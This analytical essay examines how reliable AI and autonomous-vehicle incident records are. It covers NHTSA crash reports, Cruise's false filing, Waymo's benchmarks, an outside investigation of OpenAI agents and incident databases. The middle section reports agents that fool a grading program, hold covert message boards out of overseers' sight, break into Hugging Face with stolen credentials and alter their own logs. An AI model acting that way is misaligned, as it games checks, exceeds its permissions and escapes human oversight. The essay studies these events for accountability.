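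The 2025 amendment loosened some of these duties. The previous version required companies to make a first report on the most serious crashes within one day, file every month even if they had nothing to report, and update their reports at set intervals. NHTSA dropped the last two requirements, added the $1,000 threshold, and said one report is generally enough when companies share responsibility for a crash. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley, says the amendment "significantly eases" some obligations but leaves the basic structure in place.

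Some of the reports NHTSA dropped were uninformative, and having fewer duplicates should make crashes easier to count. But the monthly report of no crashes was useful, because a company hiding a crash had to either file a false statement or visibly fail to file. Now a month without a report can mean that the company had no crashes to report, didn't know about one, or hid one. The changes also make it unsafe to compare counts from before and after June 2025, because companies no longer have to report some minor crashes.

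### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her more than 20 feet.

*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, covers what the company told the regulator, NHTSA. The morning after the crash, Cruise employees described it to NHTSA on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the relevant part from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed its one-day report. The form asked for a written account of events before, during and after the crash,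 but Cruise again omitted the dragging. It gave NHTSA the full video the same day. Ten days after the crash, it filed another report that still did not correct the account.

NHTSA therefore had the evidence almost from the start, but the written record, which goes into the dataset, was false. Someone who read only the text would have learned that a Cruise car ran over a woman whom another driver had knocked down, which sounds like bad luck. The text omitted the part that concerned the software. A completeness check would have found nothing wrong, because the crash was in the database and the report had arrived on time.

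In September 2024, Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty under a consent order with NHTSA. Under the order, it also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added details to four of them about what the driving system had done. In November 2024, it accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years in return for a $500,000 fine, cooperation and a compliance programme.

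The two penalties came to $2 million, far less than the $478 million restructuring charge. Cruise lost more from the other consequences. Newsday reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked its licence, and that the company suspended driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars. A company that expects consequences that large has a strong reason to leave out the worst detail, whatever the fine for doing so. But other companies will also have noticed that Cruise was caught and that employees it identified as responsible lost their jobs, which gives them a reason to report fully.

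The case also shows how much the written narrative depends on the company. NHTSA needed a video to find the omission in one report. Cruise made the four other amendments after its own review, and a company has less reason to be thorough when looking for its own violations.

### What the public file leaves out

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month in the companies' own words, except for a few fields that the agency generates. A company can ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. The company has to mark the exact words it wants to protect and give legal grounds. If the request is properly filed, the text stays hidden from the public until the agency's chief counsel rules on it, according to NHTSA's page explaining the data, *Standing General Order on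 Crash Reporting*.

Those three fields contain most of what an outsider would need to judge the software. If all three are redacted, a reader can still see the make and model, the month, the road conditions, what the car hit and whether an air bag deployed. But the reader may not be able to tell whether the software swerved into a parked van or another driver hit a car that was waiting at a light. Companies may have legitimate secrets in these fields, and NHTSA can read the full text, but other readers can do little more with a heavily redacted file than count crashes.

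A report filed months after a crash can still be on time, because the deadline runs from the day the company learned of the crash. Most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and some cannot send crash data to the manufacturer, which may hear about a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes than one with poor links because it knows about more of them. A long delay is a reason to ask when the company first had the information and in what form.

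Investigators reportedly found that Tesla had withheld data after two fatal crashes, which is more serious than learning of a crash late. Tesla's SEC filings do little to fill the gap. Chincholikar and Chawla looked for 36 Tesla incidents in the filings and found one, in a passage about investigations by NHTSA and the Department of Justice. That incident was in the legal-consequence class, on which their two coders could not agree.

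NHTSA also does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. A company with 100 crashes in 10 million miles has five times the crash rate of one with 200 crashes in 100 million miles, but the public file would show only that the first company had half as many crashes. According to the Tesla North blog post *NHTSA Slaps $1.5 Million Fine on Cruise for Crash Reporting Failure* (2024), Cruise's settlement required it to report its mileage. Other companies can choose whether to publish theirs.

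### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo does publish its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same places.

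The company wrote this analysis of its own product, using a method its researchers developed. They have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, so outside experts have examined the reasoning but may not have recounted the crashes.

#### How the human benchmark works

The Waymo side of the comparison is straightforward. The company takes the crashes that it reported to NHTSA, selects those in which anyone involved was hurt and divides by its mileage. The result is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The human figure, 3.77, takes more work:

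1. Waymo starts with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its service uses and leaves out freeways.
2. It counts vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two human drivers collide, both have crashed, and the mileage estimate includes both of their cars. Counting the collision once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.
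3. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.
4. It raises the human injury figure to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of all injury crashes.

A company with a stake in the result could tilt each step in its own favour. The last step, adjusting for unreported crashes, deserves the closest look because it makes human drivers appear worse. If 32% of injury crashes are missing from police records, the benchmark without the adjustment would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would have 74% fewer injury crashes instead of 82%. Also counting each human collision only once, using the national average of 1.8 vehicles per crash, would be unfair but would still leave a reduction of roughly half. Waymo did not adjust for unreported crashes in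 its figures for air bags and serious injuries, which show reductions of 82% and 95%.

The benchmark affects comparisons between cities. Waymo's injury-crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are fairly close, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but it reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Most of the gap between those percentages comes from the human benchmarks, which are 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo acknowledges that the share of unreported crashes may vary from place to place and that it applied a national estimate everywhere.

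#### What could still be wrong

The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk ones and people in old cars with few safety features. That makes it a fair way to estimate what happens when Waymo's cars replace average driving, but less useful to a sober person with a new car who is deciding whether to take a robotaxi. Waymo also could not adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026), reporting on an earlier edition of the figures, cites analysts who caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

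Driverless cars often travel with nobody inside to hurt, but this can't account for much of Waymo's reduction in injuries. Waymo says it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles. It also points out that air bags deploy whether or not the car is empty, and the reduction in air-bag crashes is about the same size as the reduction in injuries.

Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them, and crashes in which its car was legally parked, because police statistics leave out such vehicles too. It relies on police reports for serious injuries and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time, so some serious crashes could be missing from its total. Waymo's percentages imply about three serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, so reclassifying a few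 cases would change the percentage noticeably. The company does not yet give a separate figure for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a meaningful comparison.

Outsiders can check much of Waymo's safety data. Waymo offers downloads of its miles by location, the human and Waymo data for each small area, and a list of its crashes with the identification number of each report to NHTSA. Anyone can look up those numbers in the federal file and check whether Waymo classified a crash correctly. Researchers can also substitute a different benchmark. Outsiders cannot use the downloads to find crashes that Waymo failed to report, and the mileage is Waymo's own count.

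Waymo's true injury crash rate would match the human benchmark only if the company had hidden about 841 injury crashes or overstated its mileage more than fivefold. Injured people call the police, hire lawyers and talk to reporters, so hiding hundreds of these crashes would be very difficult. Smaller errors could easily go unnoticed, and correcting them might change the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 75%. The claim that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average driver on these streets is therefore much more reliable than the exact percentage.

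#### Evidence from insurance claims

Insurance claims provide another check on Waymo's own reports, because someone other than Waymo usually files them and wants to be paid. Waymo cites a 2024 study led by Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers. It found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily-injury claims. A later study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The reductions were 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared with drivers of recent car models, which partly answers the objection about old cars.

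These results agree with Waymo's own and come from claims data, a largely separate source of information about crashes. As an insurer, Swiss Re also has good reason to want accurate figures. But it did the work with Waymo, and three authors of the 2024 study also co-wrote one of the papers setting out Waymo's method, so the analysts were not fully independent of the company.

### How much does compulsory reporting catch?

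People don't always report crashes, even when the law requires it, so Waymo adjusts for unreported ones. US drivers generally have to report a crash that injures someone, but NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. For crashes that only damage property, Waymo gives NHTSA's estimate as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, though this discrepancy does not affect Waymo's injury figures.

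The comparison with medicine is more worrying. Chincholikar and Chawla cite a 2011 study in which Classen and colleagues concluded that adverse events in hospitals, meaning harm caused by care itself, may be ten times as common as earlier measurements had shown. Classen and colleagues used the Global Trigger Tool, a method in which reviewers search patients' records for clues that something went wrong, such as an order for an antidote. The hospitals already had the evidence in their files, but nobody had gone through it.

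Bird strikes on commercial aircraft are at the other end of the range, with an estimated 91% reported. Like a bird strike, a serious driverless-car crash leaves physical evidence. The car's sensors also record it, and a police officer, an injured person or an insurer often has a separate account. Waymo says its vehicles report even very slight contact, and in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

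Most harm from chatbots and hiring software is more like harm in hospitals than harm in crashes. The company holds the logs that contain the evidence, the injured person may not know that AI was involved, and nobody else is likely to report the harm. A law that copied the crash-reporting order for these systems would probably catch the cases that had already reached a court or a newspaper. To find the rest, someone would have to search the logs, as the hospital reviewers searched patients' records.

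## How independent is an outside investigation when the company controls access?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three outside researchers into its San Francisco offices to search its logs and study how its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for safety risks, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, describes what the agents did and lists the conditions of the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates the researchers could study, supplied the records they read and could remove non-public information from what they published.

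OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone, but many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and while trying to cheat they found a way to leave each other messages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to fool the grading program. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the grading worked. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

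### Seven questions and eighteen days

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour, and the investigators concluded that it had. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the required way, and an agent with an impossible task has a reason to cheat. The conclusion suits OpenAI because it moves some of the explanation from the model to the test, but it is also well supported, and any full account would need to include it.

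The questions that METR and OpenAI left out matter more. METR had earlier proposed asking whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Part of the answer to the first question came later, from the 80-odd losses of control cited in California's lawsuit. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs.

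OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because that was when a model first gained administrator access to the software the agents abused, and 13 July because that was when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. The investigators had no mandate to check the first claim, but the second matches the logs they read and Hugging Face's own account of when it cut the agents off. Almost everything they read, however, dated from 7 July or later.

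OpenAI said in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's computers after 13 July. An editor who took the incident's dates from the METR report would therefore record an event of about a week, although OpenAI described trouble lasting more than two months.

The later breach also makes the evidence from the period the investigation covered less certain. By 19 July the agents had administrator rights on the computers that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The investigators think the agents are unlikely to have changed it in any important way, but they had no logs from those last days and could not rule it out.

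While in OpenAI's offices, the researchers could not search its systems themselves and had to ask for data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said that its own staff could no longer use it either. Once they had left, they could not consult the logs. Off site, they added a passage to the report about an agent that agreed to sacrifice its own task for an experiment, and they note in a footnote that they do not know for certain whether the agent went through with it.

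### The first set of logs held less than a third of the activity

OpenAI originally invited the researchers for two days. They began on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and asked for more. OpenAI gave them about 200 others and the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on the final day. In their first draft, the researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

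On 3 August the researchers sent OpenAI a list of the records they would need to be sure they had seen everything relevant. They also offered to publish without those records, provided the report made clear what was missing. OpenAI chose that option, saying that the full set would take much longer to gather. It invited the researchers back on 5 and 6 August so they could ask how it had put the existing data together.

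During this second visit they tested whether their transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three, and OpenAI found six after a more thorough search. The company then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them and estimated the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for matches it had missed. So the transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, left out most of the activity.

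OpenAI shared this result on 12 August and offered a third visit, on the 15th and 16th. It then provided about 1,200 transcripts, found by a simple search that the researchers could understand and check. They drew another 100 messages and linked 99 of them to an agent in the new set. Some transcripts had gaps, so the researchers estimate their final collection of about 1,300 covers a little over 90% of the board's activity in the period.

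The extra data changed the findings. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team's view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they didn't understand the complex way the agents organised themselves until the last day. On the third visit, they also discovered that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though every alteration they found was small and easy to spot.

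OpenAI deserves credit for running the larger version of the test, reporting an unflattering result and supplying most of what was missing. But OpenAI alone made that decision. If it had accepted the second draft, the public would have had a report by the same three people, based on less than a third of the relevant activity. That draft warned that important events could be missing, but readers would not have learned from it what those events were.

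### Asking a model to read about its own conduct

To read every transcript in six days, each of the three researchers would have had to read about 72 a day, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words). So they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of twelve kinds of behaviour, such as evading security checks or helping other agents, the model searched the whole collection for relevant passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then wrote up the results, and the researchers read selected passages and checked what they could. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. For three of the twelve searches, the researchers did not have time to read and use much of it.

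Some errors were ordinary, such as when one agent overlooked a large amount of data while drafting a chart and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Others were closer to bias. A rogue agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the summary, replied that the first might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, because the other rogue agents had approved it. Greenblatt jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", and Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous".

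GPT-5.6 Sol also had something like a conflict of interest, since about 5% of the rogue agents had run on it. The investigators did not catch the model lying to them, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. They still defend using it, arguing that nobody could have done the work without AI in the time available. They are surely right about that, but the time was short because OpenAI limited it.

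These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The message count comes from direct searches of the board, so it depended little on the model's judgement. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is much less reliable. It rests on searches by a model that tended to favour the rogue agents, and the supporting opinion came from OpenAI's own researchers. It is also one of the report's more reassuring conclusions for the company. The authors caution that their searches could have missed worse examples. The report may instead overstate how well the agents worked together, because the authors suspect that the model exaggerated how impressive and coordinated they were.

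### Redactions, edits and the next invitation

OpenAI agreed from the start that the authors could describe the scope and terms of their work in general language, but it could remove any other non-public information. It also limited them to 30 raw excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, while their private report to the company contained more than 100. The authors paraphrased other excerpts and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. They omitted one passage that was not among the 30 because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

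Elsewhere OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used the research model, and counts of how often the agents' working environments had reset. The authors thought the details about resets made no difference to understanding the incident.

The authors state on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. If the company had cut something important and refused any wording that revealed the cut, the authors could have withheld or changed that statement, so OpenAI could not have hidden such a cut without their cooperation. Readers still have to trust the authors' judgement of what was important.

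No such statement covers the edits. OpenAI responded to drafts four times between 2 and 24 August, and the authors made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Unlike redactions, these edits aren't marked, so a reader of the finished report can't tell where an earlier draft was blunter.

The authors say in a footnote that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. The authors still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

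The admission goes against the authors' interests, which makes it easy to believe. One of their concerns serves METR and the other serves the public, but both are reasons to soften the wording. The authors do not say which of their judgements these concerns affected. The most reliable parts of the report are therefore the specific claims that OpenAI's or Hugging Face's records could disprove, and the least reliable are matters of tone and emphasis, such as the description of the exercise as "an excellent precedent".

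Such caveats also tend to get lost as a report circulates. A day after the full report came out, Greenblatt (2026) published a five-minute summary on Redwood's website, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. He mentioned the limited scope and the absence of a fee, but not the redactions, the free computing, the heavy use of AI or the worry about future access. The summary links to the full report, but a journalist or database editor in a hurry would probably read only the summary.

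### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI also published its own account on 26 August. According to The Indian Express, it was 38 pages long and covered the whole two months, while METR's was 91 pages long and mainly covered one week in more depth. A database editor might take agreement between the two as confirmation.

The two reports do not independently confirm most of the facts, because both rely on OpenAI's logs and OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's investigation. OpenAI read several drafts of METR's report, but METR did not see OpenAI's before publication and had no mandate to check its claims. If OpenAI had described an event in the logs differently, METR would have found out only when OpenAI's report was published.

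Hugging Face is a better source of confirmation. It had its own records of the attack, and its interests were those of the victim. Its account supports the date the agents lost access. Hugging Face could in principle contradict OpenAI on anything that happened on its own machines, but it can't confirm or dispute what happened on OpenAI's.

### Was it a good precedent?

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation had covered "only a small part" of what happened. He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems was probably more important than what was investigated for judging the incident's severity and whether the company was fixing the problem. Redwood had supplied one of the three investigators and would gain from presenting the work as a success, which makes his criticism more credible.

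Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, disagreed that secrecy had to limit access so much. Outsiders inspect nuclear plants and aircraft, whose makers also care about intellectual property, and Khlaaf saw no reason why AI companies could not allow similar inspections.

OpenAI has a reason for caution, because METR works with several of its competitors and AI companies worry that visiting evaluators could carry secrets to a rival. That worry could justify limiting excerpts from a secret model's reasoning. It does less to explain why the investigators could not ask whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, since they could have answered in general terms and submitted the draft for redaction like everything else.

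OpenAI said that the collaboration "sets an important precedent for the industry". One argument for that view is that the company invited the researchers in voluntarily, while its own investigation was still under way, and gave them over a thousand transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. The resulting report was embarrassing for OpenAI, and without it the public would have had only the company's own shorter account.

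The terms were also better than some that METR had accepted before. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. A right to approve a whole text is broader than a right to remove non-public information, because it lets a company block a conclusion that contains no secrets.

The August investigation was more open than what came before, but it covered much less than the whole incident. Its value as a precedent depends on which parts of it companies copied.

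### The terms OpenAI offered next

METR and Redwood were already working at OpenAI under a second set of terms. Between 21 July and 11 August, each organisation sent one researcher to review how the company monitored its agents. According to CNA, the Singapore news outlet, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a full 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the review ended. OpenAI could redact the summary, and this time the researchers could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

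Some delay is reasonable when a report describes security flaws that others could exploit. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix findings before publication. But if the investigators never return to check the fixes, readers get a list of old problems and only the company's word that it has solved them.

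In the same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The first agreements came on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
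- METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar problems.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its pilot in some detail. Apollo's terms come from its announcement, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

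| Work at OpenAI | Length | What OpenAI can keep out of the public report | What the outsiders can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | 6 days | Non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms | Whether OpenAI removed anything important |
| Monitoring review | 3 weeks | Sensitive information, and anything beyond a broad summary | Nothing about specific redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
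| Apollo Research | 4 months | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable; employees' remarks that Apollo cannot confirm | How redactions and refusals limit the conclusions |
| Transluce | 6 weeks | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected the conclusions |

The newer agreements improve on the August arrangement. Apollo has months to do its work, whereas METR had days. OpenAI has agreed in writing that a finding cannot be redacted just because it is unfavourable. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will get the complete report. Transluce will also publish a record of the access it asked for and did not get, which would help readers judge what it could have missed.

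But two of the new rules would have badly weakened the Hugging Face report. One bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. About 95% of the rogue agents ran on a research model of that kind, so under Transluce's terms METR could have published very little about the attack. Transluce's agreement covers a review of tests, and OpenAI might accept different terms for an incident. Still, a company's most advanced models are often internal, and outsiders have few other ways to learn what they do.

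Apollo can also publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. In August, several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. One mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain their behaviour. The METR report includes both remarks, but under Apollo's terms they would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof.

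The new assessors may also hear fewer such remarks. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She added that only two seemed able to talk to employees at all. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

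According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with the METR report, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give other employees a reason to tell outside investigators less. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman's public promise.

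The work has grown more in length than in scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's new assignment is narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. As thezvi points out, none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

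Goodfire's role is the least like an investigation because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. The blogger thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

Mother Jones argued that an investigation cannot be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, as is The New York Times, according to a disclosure in The Indian Express's article. The assessors published the terms, and neither lawsuit affects them.

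### Fees, donors and future work

METR took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the organization accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens.

METR says it accepted the credits to run its experiments, and unlike a fee, they made nobody there richer. But they did make the investigators more dependent on OpenAI. Over the three visits, the company raised the limit on their use of its model from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Without that increase, they could not have analysed the larger set of transcripts in time. An investigator with its own computing budget could have continued after a disagreement, but only if it could also have taken the logs with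 it.

A ban on fees also leaves other financial and personal ties in place. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that evaluators have substantial links to the AI industry through billionaires, their charitable foundations and staff who move between the two. He reviewed AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, which Transluce will use to document its conditions at OpenAI. In his reading, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator whose sister works at the company under review and offers him a lucrative job there halfway through the evaluation.

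These are reasonable questions to ask any evaluator, including METR, whose policy on fees does not answer the question about donors. Bak-Coleman calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but gaps in a standard show only that a compromised evaluator could meet it. To show that one did, he would need to point to a finding that an evaluator softened or suppressed. The Hugging Face report made OpenAI look bad, which counts somewhat against his view, though a reader can't know how an investigator with no ties would have written it. Better disclosure could close some of the gaps, and OpenAI's protocols for its four assessors already include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

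Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. He argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a company from using the possibility of future invitations to influence a current evaluation, and the footnote in the METR report confirms that investigators think about that possibility. The company doesn't have to threaten anyone, because an evaluator whose work requires access knows the company can stop granting it. The evaluator would know this even if it took no fee and had no wealthy donors or friends in the industry.

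METR lists its evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Qwen as having had no company involvement, which was possible because anyone can download those models. The logs of an incident inside OpenAI are not public, so unless a law gives investigators a right to see them, the company decides who can investigate and whether they can return.

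## How complete and accurate are databases built from news reports?

Public incident databases have an advantage over an investigation like METR's because they draw on news reports, so no developer can end their access. But their editors see only what has been published, and turning a story into an entry can introduce new errors. People do this work for the AIID and software does it for AIM, so the two collections have different faults.

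### How a story becomes an entry in the AIID

Atherton and McGregor describe the editing process in their October 2026 guide:

1. Anyone can submit a report by filling in a form with the source's web address, title, author, date and full text.
2. An editor searches the database for the same event. If it is already there, the editor attaches the report to the existing entry.
3. If the event is new, the editor asks five questions. Is there a specific event? Is there an identifiable AI system? Did the system help to cause the event? Was there harm or a credible near harm? Is the evidence adequate?
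4. The editor chooses a main source, preferably a public document such as a court filing or a regulator's notice. The next choice is an independent report that people can read without paying.
5. The editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, picks a date, and tags the developer, the deployer, the people harmed and the system involved.

An entry in the AI Incident Database can be based on a single source. Before publishing the entry, the editor compares it with that source, which should catch misreadings. A mistake by the original journalist will probably remain in the entry unless another report contradicts it. Older entries may also not meet today's standard, because the database's rules for accepting and rejecting reports keep growing.

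The search in the second step matters most for counting, since an editor who misses a match creates a duplicate. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) presents a search tool that compares the text of a new report with every existing incident and lists the closest ones. In tests on AIID data from October 2024, the right incident was among the top three for 98% of reports, but for only 77% when the tool had just the titles. The right answers were taken from the editors' own decisions, so the result doesn't show that those decisions were correct. The tests also covered only whether the tool could find the matching incident, not whether it could recognise a new incident.

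### How a story becomes an entry in AIM

The OECD describes a process for AIM that runs every day without an editor:

1. Event Registry groups news articles about the same happening into clusters. About 1,000 clusters a day mention AI.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each cluster and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
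3. The models repeat the exercise on the text of each article, and the cluster takes the most common label. If a cluster starts as an incident but two of its three articles come out as hazards, it becomes a hazard.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type and severity of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
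5. Software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them describes the same event. If none does, the cluster becomes a new entry.

The vote in the third step gives every article equal weight, so two articles that rewrite a press release outvote one based on original reporting. The OECD does not independently verify the information, and none of the five steps includes contacting anyone or checking court records.

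AIM also handles slowly developing stories poorly. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and it writes the summary when the entry first appears. In Uber's red-light case, The New York Times corrected the company's account only after two months. AIM's summary would probably have kept Uber's claim of human error. The Times story would have formed a new cluster, and unless o3-mini matched it to the old one, AIM would have counted the same incident twice. The OECD warns that articles published after the four days are likely to end up as separate events. The AIID lists both versions under one incident number.

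Neither method produces good evidence about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the AIID and AIM lack the activity logs and system details an investigator would need. In the paper's example, a chatbot insulted minority groups, and a classifier attributed this to "distributional bias", meaning roughly that the training data was skewed. That may be right, but it is too general for an engineer to know what to fix.

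### Seventy-seven matches and three cases

Mengesha and colleagues tried to use both databases to find out how often chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, US users who turned to them about suicide or self-harm.

The researchers found 77 matching entries for 2025 in AIM. Many were duplicates, and others were what they call composite narratives, which are stories about a pattern, such as chatbots' tendency to respond badly to people in distress. After removing both kinds, the researchers had three individual cases left, in which they counted four harms.

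| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AIM: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| AIM: individual cases | 1 | 3 |
| AIID: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AIID: individual cases | 2 | 6 |

Lawsuits probably explain some of the duplicates. Most of the 77 non-composite entries were about the self-harm or the litigation that followed. A family may sue months after a death, when AIM has long since stopped adding articles to the original event.

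A different problem with the AIID is that one entry can describe one victim or thousands. Its 12 matches for 2025 included six individual cases, three reports of safety tests and three composites. The researchers therefore had a language model estimate the number of harms in each. The estimated total was between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, compared with two for 2024.

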